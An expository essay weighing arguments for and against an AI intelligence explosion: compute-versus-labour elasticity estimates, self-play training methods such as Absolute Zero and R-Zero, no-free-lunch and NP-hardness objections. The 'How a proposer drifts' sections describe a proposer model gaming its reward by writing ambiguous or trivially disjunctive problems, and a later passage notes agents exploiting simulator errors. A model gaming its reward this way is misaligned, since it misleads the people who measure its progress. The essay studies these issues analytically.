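AI systems that do research add to the supply of research labour. If hardware is fixed, the benefit depends on whether more thinking can make up for fewer experiments. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes Epoch AI's objection that if labour and computing power complement each other, acceleration lasts only until computing power runs short. Epoch AI added that nobody had a good estimate of how strongly the two complement each other in AI research.

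Whitfill and Wu tried to produce one. They assume that research effort F depends on research compute K and labour L according to

F = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

where γ is the weight on compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input replaces the other. The next table shows what happens when compute stays fixed, labour increases and the two have equal weight. Research effort starts at 1.

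| Elasticity σ | Effort with 10 times the labour | Effort with 100 times the labour | Effort with 1,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 266 |

When σ is below 1, effort has a ceiling, which is twice the initial level in this example. When σ is 1 or more, additional labour can raise effort without limit.

Whether progress then becomes explosive depends on two more numbers. The exponent φ describes how existing algorithms affect the search for better ones, and proportional improvements get harder to find if it is below 1. The exponent λ is at most 1 and measures how well research divides among many workers. Whitfill and Wu derive three conditions for explosive growth:

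- If σ is greater than 1, φ + λ must exceed 1.
- If σ equals 1, φ + (1 − γ)λ must exceed 1.
- If σ is less than 1, φ alone must exceed 1.

For example, φ = 0.5 and λ = 0.6 satisfy the condition when σ is above 1, but not when σ equals 1 and compute has half the weight, because the sum is then 0.8. Whitfill and Wu consider φ > 1 implausible because a human team of constant size could then produce an explosion.

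The estimates of σ are based on how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of computing power and staff as relative prices changed between 2014 and 2024. The data contain 27 observations. In the basic model σ is 2.58, so labour can easily replace computing power. A second model uses the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest AI models. In that model σ is −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero and implies that extra labour is almost useless without more experiments.

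The results are opposite because one uses the price of computation and the other uses the price of an experiment. Computation became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies used more of it per employee, which suggests that they substituted it for labor. But leading models grew so quickly that the price of one experiment at nearly full size rose faster than wages. If progress depends on experiments of that size, the same data suggest that companies needed both computation and labor.

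The data cannot show which model is right. Whitfill and Wu had no separate figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, as at OpenAI in 2024. This makes the number of full-size experiments the same for every company and year. They warn that the assumption could make the second estimate badly wrong. Staff numbers include people who do no research, and some wages are rough estimates from job advertisements. Even an accurate value of σ for the past decade might not hold once AI supplied thousands of times as much labour per chip.

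### Tadepalli's two conditions

Whitfill and Wu ask what happens once AI can fully replace human researchers. Tadepalli models the period before that, when AI can perform only some research tasks. In his model, capability is the share of research tasks that AI can perform, and efficiency is the amount of work it does on those tasks per unit of inference compute. Human staff and hardware stay fixed. The tasks complement one another, so fast progress on some cannot fully make up for slow progress on others.

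Greater efficiency alone can raise research output only up to a limit, because people still have to do the remaining tasks. With Tadepalli's baseline value for how easily one task can substitute for another, automating half of them raises output at most about sixfold, even if AI labour is unlimited. At 90% the limit is about 370-fold. Greater capability alone also has a limit, because spreading the same chips over more tasks does not create more AI labour. If the chips supply as much labour as nine human workforces, AI and people together can produce at most ten times the original output, however many tasks AI can perform.

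Software-only acceleration therefore requires progress in both efficiency and capability to outpace the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Tadepalli expresses each as a rate of return on a doubling of cumulative research input. Efficiency returns are the number of times efficiency doubles, and capability returns are the number of times the limit set by human tasks doubles. Acceleration continues only if both exceed 1.

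Efficiency has grown at a continuous rate of 0.92 per year, or about 2.5-fold annually, while research labour has grown at a rate of 0.86. Dividing the first rate by the second gives efficiency returns of 1.07. This means each doubling of research input makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, slightly more than the doubling needed to maintain the pace of progress.

Nobody has a full list of research tasks, so the estimate for capability takes more steps:

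1. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, measures a model's time horizon, the length of task (in the time a skilled person needs) that it completes half of the time. This has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, which is a continuous rate of 1.93 per year.
2. Better software accounts for an estimated 46% of that growth. The rest came from more computing power, which the model holds fixed.
3. Tadepalli estimates how work is spread over short and long tasks from the tasks in METR's tests. On his estimate, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before.
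4. Comparing the resulting rate of automation with the growth in research labour, and allowing for the way tasks complement one another, gives capability returns of 3.45.

Tadepalli then drew the inputs at random 200,000 times from ranges that reflect the published evidence.

| | Baseline | 95% interval | Share of draws above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
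| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Both | | | 49% |

Tadepalli stresses that the 49% figure depends on the ranges he chose and on the model being correct, so it is not the probability of software-only acceleration. He is more confident that efficiency is the likelier bottleneck, since it had the lower returns in 80% of draws. The speed of efficiency progress is also the largest source of uncertainty. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produced acceleration, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth. Other published estimates of returns to software research are inconclusive, with central values ranging from 0.83 for computer chess to 1.89 for language models.

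The capability estimate is also based on a narrow set of tasks. Ord points out that a system that completed METR's kind of task with perfect reliability could have an infinite time horizon, even if it still learned slowly from experience or lacked creativity. Research may depend on creativity and the ability to learn quickly from experience.

The most important omission from Tadepalli's model is computing power for training and experiments. The model includes only the inference compute that runs AI researchers, so it cannot show whether a shortage of training or experiment compute would prevent acceleration. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats these as separate bottlenecks from a shortage of human labour or inference compute. A real company would also have to divide its chips among all three uses, so a large training run would leave fewer for AI researchers.

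Even a modest role for experiments could change the result. Suppose research effort combines labour and experimental compute with σ = 1, and that both grew equally fast in the past. The historical returns would still be 1.07, but once experimental compute stopped growing, only labour's share of those returns would remain. If experiments had a weight of one half, returns would fall to about 0.53, and any weight above about 7% would push them below 1.

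Tadepalli names other gaps. His figures for labour and efficiency cover different periods, which makes their ratio less reliable. The model never reaches full automation. If AI chose research directions better than the best human researchers, the model would count this only as greater efficiency at that task, so it leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman judgement. Some of these omissions make acceleration look too easy and others too hard.

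### Ceilings and slowdowns

Arguments from limited hardware often fail to distinguish three claims: that a ceiling exists, that it is near, and that growth will slow before reaching it. Physics supports the first, but the other two each need separate evidence.

Ord lists several places where an intelligence explosion might stop. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn new facts and could not predict every chaotic system. The available energy and matter, silicon chips, neural networks and the training data impose lower limits. These limits could be far apart, so reaching one does not show that a system is close to the others. Moving to a better type of chip or algorithm could also raise the current limit.

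How soon growth reaches a ceiling depends heavily on the growth rate. Nachtrieb and Smith compare human energy use, about 633 exajoules per year, with the sunlight that reaches the Earth, which is about 8,600 times as much. Demand that grows at a continuous rate r reaches that ceiling after ln(8,600)/r years, which is about 420 years at 2.14%, the average rate since 1964, and about 60 years at 15%. At 15%, doubling the ceiling would add less than five years. But AI still uses only a small part of the world's energy, so total demand is growing much more slowly than 15%, and 60 years is too short as a forecast.

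Nobody knows how much software on fixed hardware can still improve. *Modeling a constant compute automated AI R&D process* predicts that the returns to research will fall as systems approach the most intelligence the hardware could support, but notes that they might stay high for a while if present systems are far from that point.

Growth can also slow well below a ceiling, or without one. In the standard S-shaped curve, the relative growth rate falls in proportion to the remaining distance to the ceiling, so it has halved by the midpoint. If capability instead improves at a rate proportional to its own square root, each doubling takes about 41% longer than the last, but capability still grows without limit.

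Growth could be slower than the most explosive models predict and still be very fast. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* simulates research by AI with hardware held constant. It finds that AI progress, averaged over one year, could easily be more than three times as fast as in recent years and might be more than ten times as fast, but would not be 30 times as fast without a major change in methods. Ord notes that even a constant tenfold speed-up would compress a decade of progress into each year.

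## Fixed tasks and systems that set their own tasks

More hardware can't help a system that already does its tasks perfectly. Suppose task x comes up with frequency d(x) and the system solves it with probability s(x). Its score on the task distribution is Σ d(x)s(x). The frequencies add up to 1, so the score can't exceed 1. It reaches 1 only if the system always solves every task that comes up, and after that no change to the system counts as an improvement.

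This limits only the score, so the system may still get faster or get better at things the tasks don't cover. How soon the limit matters depends on the tasks. A test of school arithmetic leaves little room for improvement, while a system could keep improving for a very long time on a list of every open problem in mathematics.

Training usually stalls before the score reaches 1, because with methods such as GRPO the model learns nothing from a problem it solves in every attempt. Errors in the tasks can also keep the maximum score below 1. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) started with 5,000 theorems that software had translated into Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. They discarded about a third because a language model judged that translation errors had made them unprovable.

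The same paper shows a model reaching the ceiling. The model trained on problems written by a second model, which stayed unchanged. It could soon solve most of the problems the second model could write, so fewer and fewer were hard enough to learn from.

### PowerPlay and POET

A system can avoid running out of tasks by making new ones. Schmidhuber's *PowerPlay* (2011) searches for a new task and a change to the solver at the same time. It accepts the pair only if the old solver fails at the new task and the changed solver can do the new task and all earlier ones. The search tries simple pairs first, so it tends to add the easiest task that the solver cannot yet do.

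Wang, Lehman, Clune and Stanley introduced POET in 2019 to train simulated two-legged walkers on obstacle courses. POET altered existing courses at random and kept new ones that were neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers. It also tried walkers on one another's courses, because practice on one course was sometimes the best preparation for another. In this way POET created an automatic curriculum, a sequence of tasks that the system chooses to suit its current ability.

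### Absolute Zero

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, cite both lines of work as forerunners of their method, in which one language model writes programming puzzles and also solves them:

1. The model sees a few of its earlier puzzles and writes a different program, together with an input.
2. Python runs the program twice. The system rejects programs that crash, use forbidden packages or give inconsistent results. Otherwise, the output becomes part of the puzzle.
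3. The model solves puzzles with a part missing. It may have to predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits several examples.
4. Python checks the answer. Any input that gives the right output is correct, and a program must also work on examples the model hasn't seen.
5. Reinforcement learning rewards the model both for correct answers and for useful puzzles.

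The only puzzle that Zhao and colleagues supplied was a program that returns its input unchanged.

If the solver succeeds in a share s of its attempts, the proposer's reward is 1 − s, except that puzzles solved every time or never earn nothing. This favours puzzles that the solver manages only occasionally. With n attempts and a true success rate of p, the average reward is

(1 − p) − (1 − p)ⁿ

where the second term removes the cases in which every attempt fails. With eight attempts, the average reward peaks at about 0.65, when the solver succeeds 26% of the time. A puzzle that it solves 1% of the time earns only about 0.07, because all eight attempts usually fail.

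The main experiments used versions of Qwen2.5, a family of open models. The seven-billion-parameter coding version raised its average score on mathematics and programming tests from 40.2% to 50.4%. That was 1.8 points above the best comparable model trained on problems that people had collected. Gains grew with model size, from about 6 points at three billion parameters to about 13 at 14 billion. On tests that resembled the puzzles, the smallest model levelled off after about 200 training steps, while the larger ones kept improving.

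Training the proposer helped only slightly. With the general version of the seven-billion-parameter model, the full method scored 46.8%, compared with 45.4% when only the solver was trained. Hiding the earlier puzzles from the proposer lowered the score more, to 43.8%, possibly because the new puzzles were less varied.

### R-Zero

Python can't check most mathematics questions written in ordinary language, which is why R-Zero relies on the solver's majority vote. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, start with two copies of the same model as proposer and solver, and the solver answers each question ten times. If a share a of its answers match the most common one, the proposer's reward is

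1 − 2|a − ½|

minus a penalty for writing similar questions. The reward is highest when half of the answers agree.

The next table shows a four-billion-parameter model's results over four rounds. The score is an average over mathematics tests, and Google's Gemini model judged whether the labels were correct.

| Round | Mathematics score | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 42.6% | |
| 1 | 48.1% | 71.0% |
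| 2 | 48.4% | 56.2% |
| 3 | 49.1% | 48.8% |
| 4 | 46.5% | 42.2% |

Most of the gain came in the first round. In later rounds, the questions became harder and the solver's majority vote became less reliable. Grading the labels with OpenAI's GPT-4o gave higher accuracy figures, but they still fell from 79% to 63% over the first three rounds. The timing of the decline varies. The 15-round run of R-Zero described earlier did not begin to decline until round 9.

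Wrong labels are probably not the only cause of the decline. A model with 0.6 billion parameters began to decline after the first round, when about 71% of its labels were correct, while the larger model was still improving when fewer than half of its labels were correct. Huang, Yu and colleagues suggest that a loss of diversity also contributes.

They also tried using a single model for both roles, but it peaked after one round, and its labels were less accurate from the start. Absolute Zero also uses a single model, but Python supplies its answers.

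However, a reliable checker did not guarantee a better result. At its best point, a four-billion-parameter model trained with R-Zero scored about three points higher on mathematics than the same model trained with Absolute Zero. R-Zero used mathematics questions for training while Absolute Zero used Python puzzles, so R-Zero's more relevant tasks may have made up for its poorer labels.

### How a proposer drifts

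Suppose a proposer can write four kinds of question, and its reward is highest when the solver succeeds half the time. An answer can count as a success if it matches the majority vote among the solver's own answers, as in R-Zero, or if a checker with access to the correct answer accepts it.

| Question | Answers that match the majority | Reward from the vote | Correct answers | Reward from a sound checker |
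|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and moderately hard | 50% | 1 | 50% | 1 |
| Contains a common trap | 50% | 1 | 30% | 0.6 |
| Ambiguous, with no correct answer | 50% | 1 | 0% | 0 |
| Already mastered | 95% | 0.1 | 95% | 0.1 |

The vote gives the first three questions the same reward, although only the first has a correct label. On the second, the majority answer is the tempting wrong one, so training makes that mistake more common. R-Zero's filter would keep all three, because it accepts any question on which three to seven of the ten answers agree.

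The proposer can then shift toward ambiguous questions even if it starts with mostly clear ones. Suppose 90% of its questions are clear and 10% are ambiguous. Over five rounds, the solver learns the method that the clear questions require, and agreement on them rises from 50% to 90% in steps of 10 percentage points. The reward for writing them falls steadily from 1 to 0.2. Each ambiguous question is unclear in its own way, so practice on one doesn't help with the next, and the reward for writing them stays at 1.

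If each round multiplies the proposer's tendency to write each kind of question by that kind's reward, clear questions fall to 88% of the total after the second round, 63% after the fourth and 26% after the fifth. By then, nearly three quarters of the questions have no correct answer, but the proposer's average reward is higher than if it had kept the original mix. A sound checker would give the ambiguous questions no reward in the first round. The proposer could then keep its reward high only by finding harder questions that still have answers.

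### Drift with a sound checker

A proof checker can confirm that a proof is valid, but not that the theorem was worth proving. Bailey and colleagues tested whether this matters over about 200 rounds, with a seven-billion-parameter model that proves theorems in Lean. They kept a fixed list of 3,323 target theorems. For each one not yet proved, a proposer wrote a simpler, related problem, and the solver attempted both the target and the new problem eight times per round. The proposer received a higher reward for problems the solver rarely solved, but none for impossible problems or for the easiest 30%.

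A third copy of the model, called the Guide, scored each new problem on how clearly it was stated and how relevant it was to its target, and the proposer's reward was multiplied by this score. Without the Guide, long statements made of many alternatives joined by "or" eventually made up over 80% of the proposer's problems, compared with less than 10% of the targets. The solver had more solvable problems to practise on but proved fewer of the targets.

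The Guide's effect on the final result was modest. By fitting curves to the results, Bailey and colleagues estimated that the solver would level off at 67.1% of targets solved with the Guide and 65.5% without it. They treat differences below 1.1 points with caution. Showing the proposer a target mattered more. When they removed the Guide and stopped showing the proposer targets, it still wrote many difficult problems, but the solver did no better than with ordinary reinforcement learning on the target list.

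The full method levelled off about 7% higher than ordinary reinforcement learning. It also proved more targets than a related model with 671 billion parameters, although it had more than 1,000 attempts at each theorem and the larger model had only four. These figures concern theorems in the training list, so they do not show how well the model would prove new ones. The fitted curve levels off by construction, so the 67% estimate is weak evidence of a real ceiling.

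The solver can also cause a stall. With another training method, its answers became so uniform that it solved most problems either every time or never. The proposer then received hardly any reward and stopped learning.

### Newer ways of choosing and building tasks

Several methods tie the proposer to problems people care about. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) adds a small set of human-labelled examples to the R-Zero approach. An eight-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 3 points higher on mathematics than it did with R-Zero, and its training drifted less.

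*CompassPlay* (2026) points out that a problem's success rate does not show how much the solver would gain from practising on it. Its method calculates how training on the problem would change the solver's weights and compares this with the change from training on a set of reference problems. The proposer gets a higher reward when the two changes point in similar directions. In the programming experiments, the reference problems came from outside the system and had known solutions.

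Other methods generate longer tasks in which an agent must act. In *Explorer-Zero* (2026), the proposer explores an environment and then writes a task based on what it did. For example, if it found a file, changed a date in it and sent it to someone, it could ask the solver to produce the same result. The proposer's actions show that the task is possible, and the saved intermediate states let the solver earn partial credit. *Dr. Zero* (2026) has a proposer write questions that a solver answers by searching for information. As the solver improves, the proposer gets less reward for simple questions. *Agent0* trains two agents from the same starting model and gives them tools.

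These systems generate tasks within environments that people provide. Generating the environment too is harder, because the proposer would need to supply a simulator and a way to judge success. Bailey and colleagues suggest that one neural network could simulate a world while another judged what happened in it. Either network could be wrong, so an agent might learn to exploit an error in the simulated physics. POET avoided this problem by keeping the physics fixed and varying only the terrain.

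### Whether self-set tasks escape the ceiling

Absolute Zero cannot run out of tasks, because Python can express infinitely many programs. But an endless supply of tasks does not guarantee endless progress. A proposer could keep setting multiplication problems with more digits, and the solver would face ever harder problems while learning little beyond multiplication.

People still decide what kinds of task are possible and which ones count as interesting. Zhao and colleagues chose Python, the three kinds of puzzle and the reward formula. They also excluded programs with random outputs and started from a model already trained on human text. Bailey and colleagues wrote the Guide's instructions after reading problems from a long trial run and noting their flaws. Some such choice is unavoidable because no learner does better than any other when all possible problems are weighted equally, as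 the next section explains.

Self-set tasks also make progress harder to measure. If the proposer keeps adjusting the difficulty so that the solver succeeds half the time, the solver's score stays near 50% whether it is improving, not improving or practising on meaningless tasks. Measuring progress requires tests that the proposer doesn't control, and a fixed test can't measure improvement beyond its maximum score. Over a long run, people would have to keep replacing the tests or compare successive versions of the system directly.

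There is good evidence that some practice transfers. Zhao and colleagues trained their models only on Python puzzles, but the two seven-billion-parameter models gained 10.9 and 15.2 points on mathematics. Models that other researchers trained on collections of programming problems gained only 0.65 points on average. Huang, Yu and colleagues found that practice on self-written mathematics questions also raised scores on tests of general knowledge and reasoning.

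It is less clear whether the practice created new abilities. After training with Absolute Zero, the general seven-billion-parameter model averaged 46.8% on the mathematics and programming tests. The standard instruction-following version of the same model, which had not trained on these puzzles, averaged 46.7%. Absolute Zero therefore roughly matched conventional training without using human-written practice tasks, but it may mostly have brought out abilities that the base model already had. Comparing the models over many attempts, as Strozzi did, would help show whether it also created new ones.

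### The case for open-endedness

Hughes and colleagues argue in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024) that a system can't go far beyond human knowledge if it learns only from a fixed dataset. They call a system open-ended if it keeps producing outputs that are novel and learnable to an observer. Outputs are novel if later ones are increasingly hard to predict from what the observer has already seen, and learnable if seeing more of them makes them easier to predict. A stream of random digits isn't learnable, because seeing more digits doesn't help the observer predict the next ones, and a repeated multiplication table isn't novel, because the observer can soon predict all of it.

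Zhao and colleagues also worry that human-designed tasks could hold back a system that had surpassed people. Their results support the claim that a model can improve without human-written practice tasks, but don't show that it could keep improving indefinitely.

One reply is that something can be novel and learnable without being useful. A system that kept inventing board games, each building on the strategies of the last, could satisfy both conditions without helping anyone cure a disease. The definition also depends on the observer, so someone has to decide whose surprise and understanding count.

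Schaul accepts that a closed system could be open-ended, but thinks it would need a "meta-critic" to decide which language games the agent should play. The meta-critic could judge a game after the agent had practised it for a while, which he considers easier than predicting its effects. He adds that a sample of the tasks people care about could guide the choice. *CompassPlay* uses its reference problems in much this way.

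Chen and colleagues use "open-ended" only for systems that also change the criteria by which they judge improvement. Nearly all of the papers in their survey study bounded systems, which improve against a fixed external standard, so there is little evidence about how open-ended systems would behave. They also argue that better verifiers would not settle which problems deserve attention.

Bailey and colleagues expect that a fixed Guide will not be enough for the hardest theorems, because the most useful practice problems change as the solver improves. But a Guide that learned could drift as the proposer did. They suggest training it to favour problems that soon led to a proof of the target theorem, which would keep its training tied to a list of theorems chosen by people.

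## Results about the hardest or the average problem

An impossibility result can make assumptions about the task distribution without naming any tasks. A single hard problem is enough to prove a worst-case bound. Other results average over all definable problems, but most of these have no pattern and nobody will ever need to solve them.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

David Wolpert and William Macready proved in 1997 that all search methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem. A small case shows why. Suppose boxes A, B and C each contain a 0 or a 1, and a program opens them one at a time until it finds a 1 or has opened all three. There are eight ways to fill the boxes, and each is a function that gives every box a value. The table compares two search orders.

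| Values in A, B, C | Boxes opened in the order A, B, C | Boxes opened in the order C, B, A |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 1.75 | 1.75 |

Every other order has the same average. Whichever box the program opens next, half of the functions that fit the values seen so far have a 1 there. So in any order, the program opens one box for four of the eight functions, two boxes for two of them and three boxes for the other two, which makes 14 boxes in total.

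Suppose that the function 1, 0, 0 never occurs. The order A, B, C then averages 13/7, or about 1.86 boxes, while C, B, A averages 11/7, or about 1.57. Removing 0, 0, 0 or 1, 1, 1 instead would leave all orders tied, because every order does equally well on those, but removing any one of the other six functions gives some orders an advantage.

The same reasoning applies to learning. If a learner has seen the values in A and B and must predict C, exactly two functions fit. They disagree about C, so any prediction is right for one and wrong for the other. AISafety.info's *what are the no free lunch theorems* explains that an algorithm that beats chance on some sequences must do worse on others.

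### Structure in real problems

Goldblum and colleagues argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) that the problems people care about share a lot of structure. They describe structure in terms of algorithmic complexity, and note that nearly all possible sequences are close to the maximum complexity for their length, but such sequences are extremely rare in practice.

A no-free-lunch average gives almost no weight to simple rules such as "answer yes if the input has more 1s than 0s", even for small problems. A rule that answers yes or no to every input of 20 binary digits is a list of 1,048,576 answers. Programs of up to 1,000 bits can produce fewer than one in 2^1,047,000 of the possible lists.

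A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to prefer some explanations to others that fit the data equally well. Goldblum and colleagues argue that the biases of neural networks suit real problems. Guerzhoy gives the example of convolutional networks, whose design makes them particularly easy to train on photographs. Such a bias worsens performance on some patternless problems, but those rarely come up.

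Yampolskiy also applies the theorem to self-improvement, arguing that searching all possible mind designs is infeasible because nothing is known that would narrow the search. But if similar designs tend to perform similarly, a system can narrow the search by testing its earlier versions. Grigoryan (2026), in *Computational irreducibility and the limits of optimization*, warns against confusing "no algorithm is universally best" with "no better algorithm exists for my problem". Only the second statement would stop a system from improving at its own tasks, and the theorem does not imply it.

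### Chollet's argument and Yudkowsky's reply

The AI researcher François Chollet relied on the theorem in a 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. He reasoned that if no algorithm outperforms chance across all possible problems, general intelligence does not exist, and intelligence makes sense only in relation to a specific problem. He added that every known intelligent system is highly specialised, and that people are specialised in being human. On this view, a machine has no general ability that it could keep improving. Chollet's other argument, that intelligence depends on a body, an environment and a culture, does not need the theorem.

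Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) responded in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). His main example is Laplace's rule for predicting a coin that may be biased. After M heads and N tails, the rule gives the next flip a probability of

(M + 1)/(M + N + 2)

of landing heads. It starts at 50%, rises to 5/6 after four heads in a row, and is about two thirds after 150 heads and 75 tails. A method that always predicts heads with a probability of 73% is ideal for one particular coin, while Laplace's rule soon does almost as well on that coin and also adapts to others.

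Laplace's rule also loses little when there is nothing to learn. A fair coin makes every sequence of flips equally likely, which is the premise of the no-free-lunch theorem. On average, encoding 1,000 such flips with the rule takes about 4 more bits than with a constant prediction of 50%. If the coin lands heads 90% of the time, the rule takes about 526 fewer bits than the constant prediction.

Yudkowsky concludes that some methods are more general than others in a world with patterns. A person can notice that a coin is repeating heads, tails, tails, whereas Laplace's rule only estimates that a third of the flips are heads. People can also work on the Moon, where nobody evolved to live, because past experience is still a good guide there.

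Yudkowsky's reply shows that the theorem doesn't rule out an increasingly general learner. It doesn't show that an intelligence explosion is possible, because methods can differ in generality even if each further improvement is much harder to find than the last. Yudkowsky says he is assessing only Chollet's arguments.

### What NP-hardness rules out

A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would also provide fast methods for every problem in NP. "Fast" here means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. If P and NP differ, no fast method can solve every instance of an NP-hard problem exactly. A system may still do well on such a problem in several ways:

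- It can accept an approximate answer. The travelling salesman problem asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. If a direct road is never longer than a detour, a fast method that Nicos Christofides published in 1976 finds a route at most 50% longer than the shortest.
- The instances it meets may be easy. Deciding whether three colours are enough to colour a network, with no two linked points the same colour, is NP-hard. But if a network has 100 points and links each pair with a probability of one half, it contains on average about 61,000 groups of four points that are all linked to one another. Finding one such group proves that three colours are too few.
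- The instances may have helpful structure. In the satisfiability problem, or SAT, one must choose true or false for each variable so as to meet a list of conditions, each of which offers alternatives. Guerzhoy points out that SAT is easy when no condition offers more than two alternatives, although it is NP-hard in general.

Finding an approximate solution can be NP-hard too. If each condition in a SAT problem can be met in three ways, each involving a different variable, setting the variables at random meets seven eighths of the conditions on average. Johan Håstad proved that guaranteeing any larger fixed share is NP-hard, even when some setting of the variables would meet them all.

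### Whether only hardware helps

The travelling salesman problem is a counterexample to Yampolskiy's expectation that better solutions to hard problems would come from more hardware and not from more intelligence. With 20 cities, there are about 6 × 10¹⁶ possible round trips, and a computer that checks a billion per second needs almost two years to try them all. The Held–Karp algorithm, published in 1962, stores the best way to cover each smaller group of cities, so it never works out the same part of a route twice. It needs roughly 400 million steps, or less than half a second at the same speed.

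Getting the same gain from hardware would require a computer about 145 million times as fast. A computer 20 times as fast would let the exhaustive search handle only one more city in the same time. Better algorithms have also improved approximations. Before Christofides, a simpler method guaranteed only a route at most twice as long as the shortest.

Yampolskiy is right that some difficulty remains however good the program is. For 60 cities, Held–Karp would need about 130,000 years at a billion steps per second. If P and NP differ, no successor will find a method that is fast for every set of cities. Yet in 2006 researchers used methods that exploit the structure of particular instances to find the shortest route through 85,900 points in a problem from chip manufacturing.

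He also cites proofs that knowing the solution to a smaller instance of a problem need not make the larger one easier. For example, knowing the shortest route through 59 cities does not provide a fast way to find the shortest route through 60 in every case. This is again a worst-case result about exact answers. If direct roads are never longer than detours, inserting the new city next to its nearest neighbour on the old route gives a route that exceeds the shortest possible one by at most twice the distance between those two cities.

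### A proof that learning human-like behaviour is intractable

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make the most ambitious use of worst-case hardness against AI in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can draw as many examples as she likes, each pairing a situation with a person's behaviour in it. The examples contain no errors, and she may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. She has to find a program within a fixed length limit that behaves like a person.

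The standard for success is low. If two of eight possible behaviours would be human-like in each situation, random choice succeeds 25% of the time. Dr Ingenia's program must beat that by a margin that may shrink as situations become more complex, but no faster than the inverse of some fixed power of their length. Her method may also sometimes fail to find such a program.

The proof uses another problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. A source produces pairs of an input and a yes-or-no output. Either a short, fast program predicts every output, or no program of that length does noticeably better than guessing. One must decide which is the case. Van Rooij and colleagues cite a proof by Shuichi Hirahara that this is intractable, meaning that no fast method can always do it (under standard assumptions about hard problems). Their argument then has four steps:

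1. Suppose that a fast learning method for Dr Ingenia's problem exists.
2. Give it examples from the source in Perfect-vs-Chance, treating the inputs as situations and the outputs as behaviours.
3. Run it several times, test each resulting program on new examples and keep the best.
4. If the best program clearly beats chance, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.

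This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which is impossible, so the learning method can't exist. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the near future will be a "decoy" that stops resembling human thought when tested rigorously. They consider Dr Ingenia's problem a lower bound on the difficulty of the real one, because real engineers have worse data than she does.

Guerzhoy's objection, described earlier, concerns the second step. A method that learns well from human behaviour need not learn anything from the sources in Perfect-vs-Chance, so its failure on them does not show that it would fail on human behaviour. The theorem shows only the much weaker claim that no fast method learns from every source a computer can sample efficiently.

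This also undermines the claim to a lower bound. Van Rooij and colleagues made Dr Ingenia's job easier by giving her perfect data, but they made it harder by requiring a method that works for arbitrary sources. Nobody has shown that the perfect data makes the job easier by more than the added requirement makes it harder.

One possible defence of the proof is that human behaviour is almost arbitrary. Van Rooij and colleagues stress that people can handle an unlimited range of situations and, with pen and paper, can in principle carry out any computation. Guerzhoy replies that in practice people may use only known algorithms or close variants, and that the training data could include code for these. If the data also included people's written working, the learner would have intermediate steps to learn from. Repairing the proof would require a precise mathematical description of human behaviour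 and an argument that no inductive bias makes it learnable.

Van Rooij and colleagues also point to the failures of current systems in rigorous tests, which they say their theorem would predict. But too little data or a poor training method would also produce failures, so these tests cannot confirm that the task is intractable. Van Rooij and Guest repeated the conclusion in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper listed by Radboud University.

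Even a repaired proof would apply only to learning human-like behaviour from examples of it. A system that improves at mathematics using a proof checker doesn't have to behave like a person, and the checker gives it information that Dr Ingenia's examples do not contain.

### Problems that are hard on average

Cryptography depends on a stronger kind of hardness. A cipher would be useless if only its hardest key resisted attack, so cryptographers look for problems in which nearly every randomly chosen instance is hard. For example, a computer can multiply two large prime numbers almost instantly, but in 2020 researchers used about 2,700 years of processor time to recover the two prime factors of a 250-digit number.

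Cryptographers also design functions whose outputs look random to any fast program that lacks a secret key, if the key is much longer than the 20-bit one discussed earlier. A short program that contains the key predicts every output, but a fast learner that sees only examples can't do noticeably better than chance. Learning is this hard for nearly every key, so a typical instance is hard too. Guerzhoy notes that nobody has shown such functions arise naturally in human behaviour.

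A simpler case shows how a small amount of noise can make learning hard. Suppose a secret rule picks out some of the 1,000 positions in a string of binary digits. Each example is a random string with a label that shows whether the number of 1s in the secret positions is odd or even. If all the labels are correct, a computer can quickly find the positions from a little over 1,000 examples by solving a system of equations.

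If one label in ten is wrong, each label carries only about 0.53 bits, so the learner needs at least 1,900 or so examples. A few thousand examples contain enough information, but the usual way of solving the equations fails because it combines many labels and their errors build up. A combination of 10 labels is right about 55% of the time, and a combination of 50 only 50.0007% of the time. Picking 1,000 examples at random until every label in the set is correct would take about 6 × 10⁴⁵ attempts on average. Better methods exist, but no known method has a running time that grows only as a fixed power of the number of positions.

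Nobody has proved that these problems are hard. A proof would also show that P and NP differ, which is an open question. But decades of attempts have not produced a fast method for ordinary computers, so it would be unwise to assume that a self-improving program would find one.

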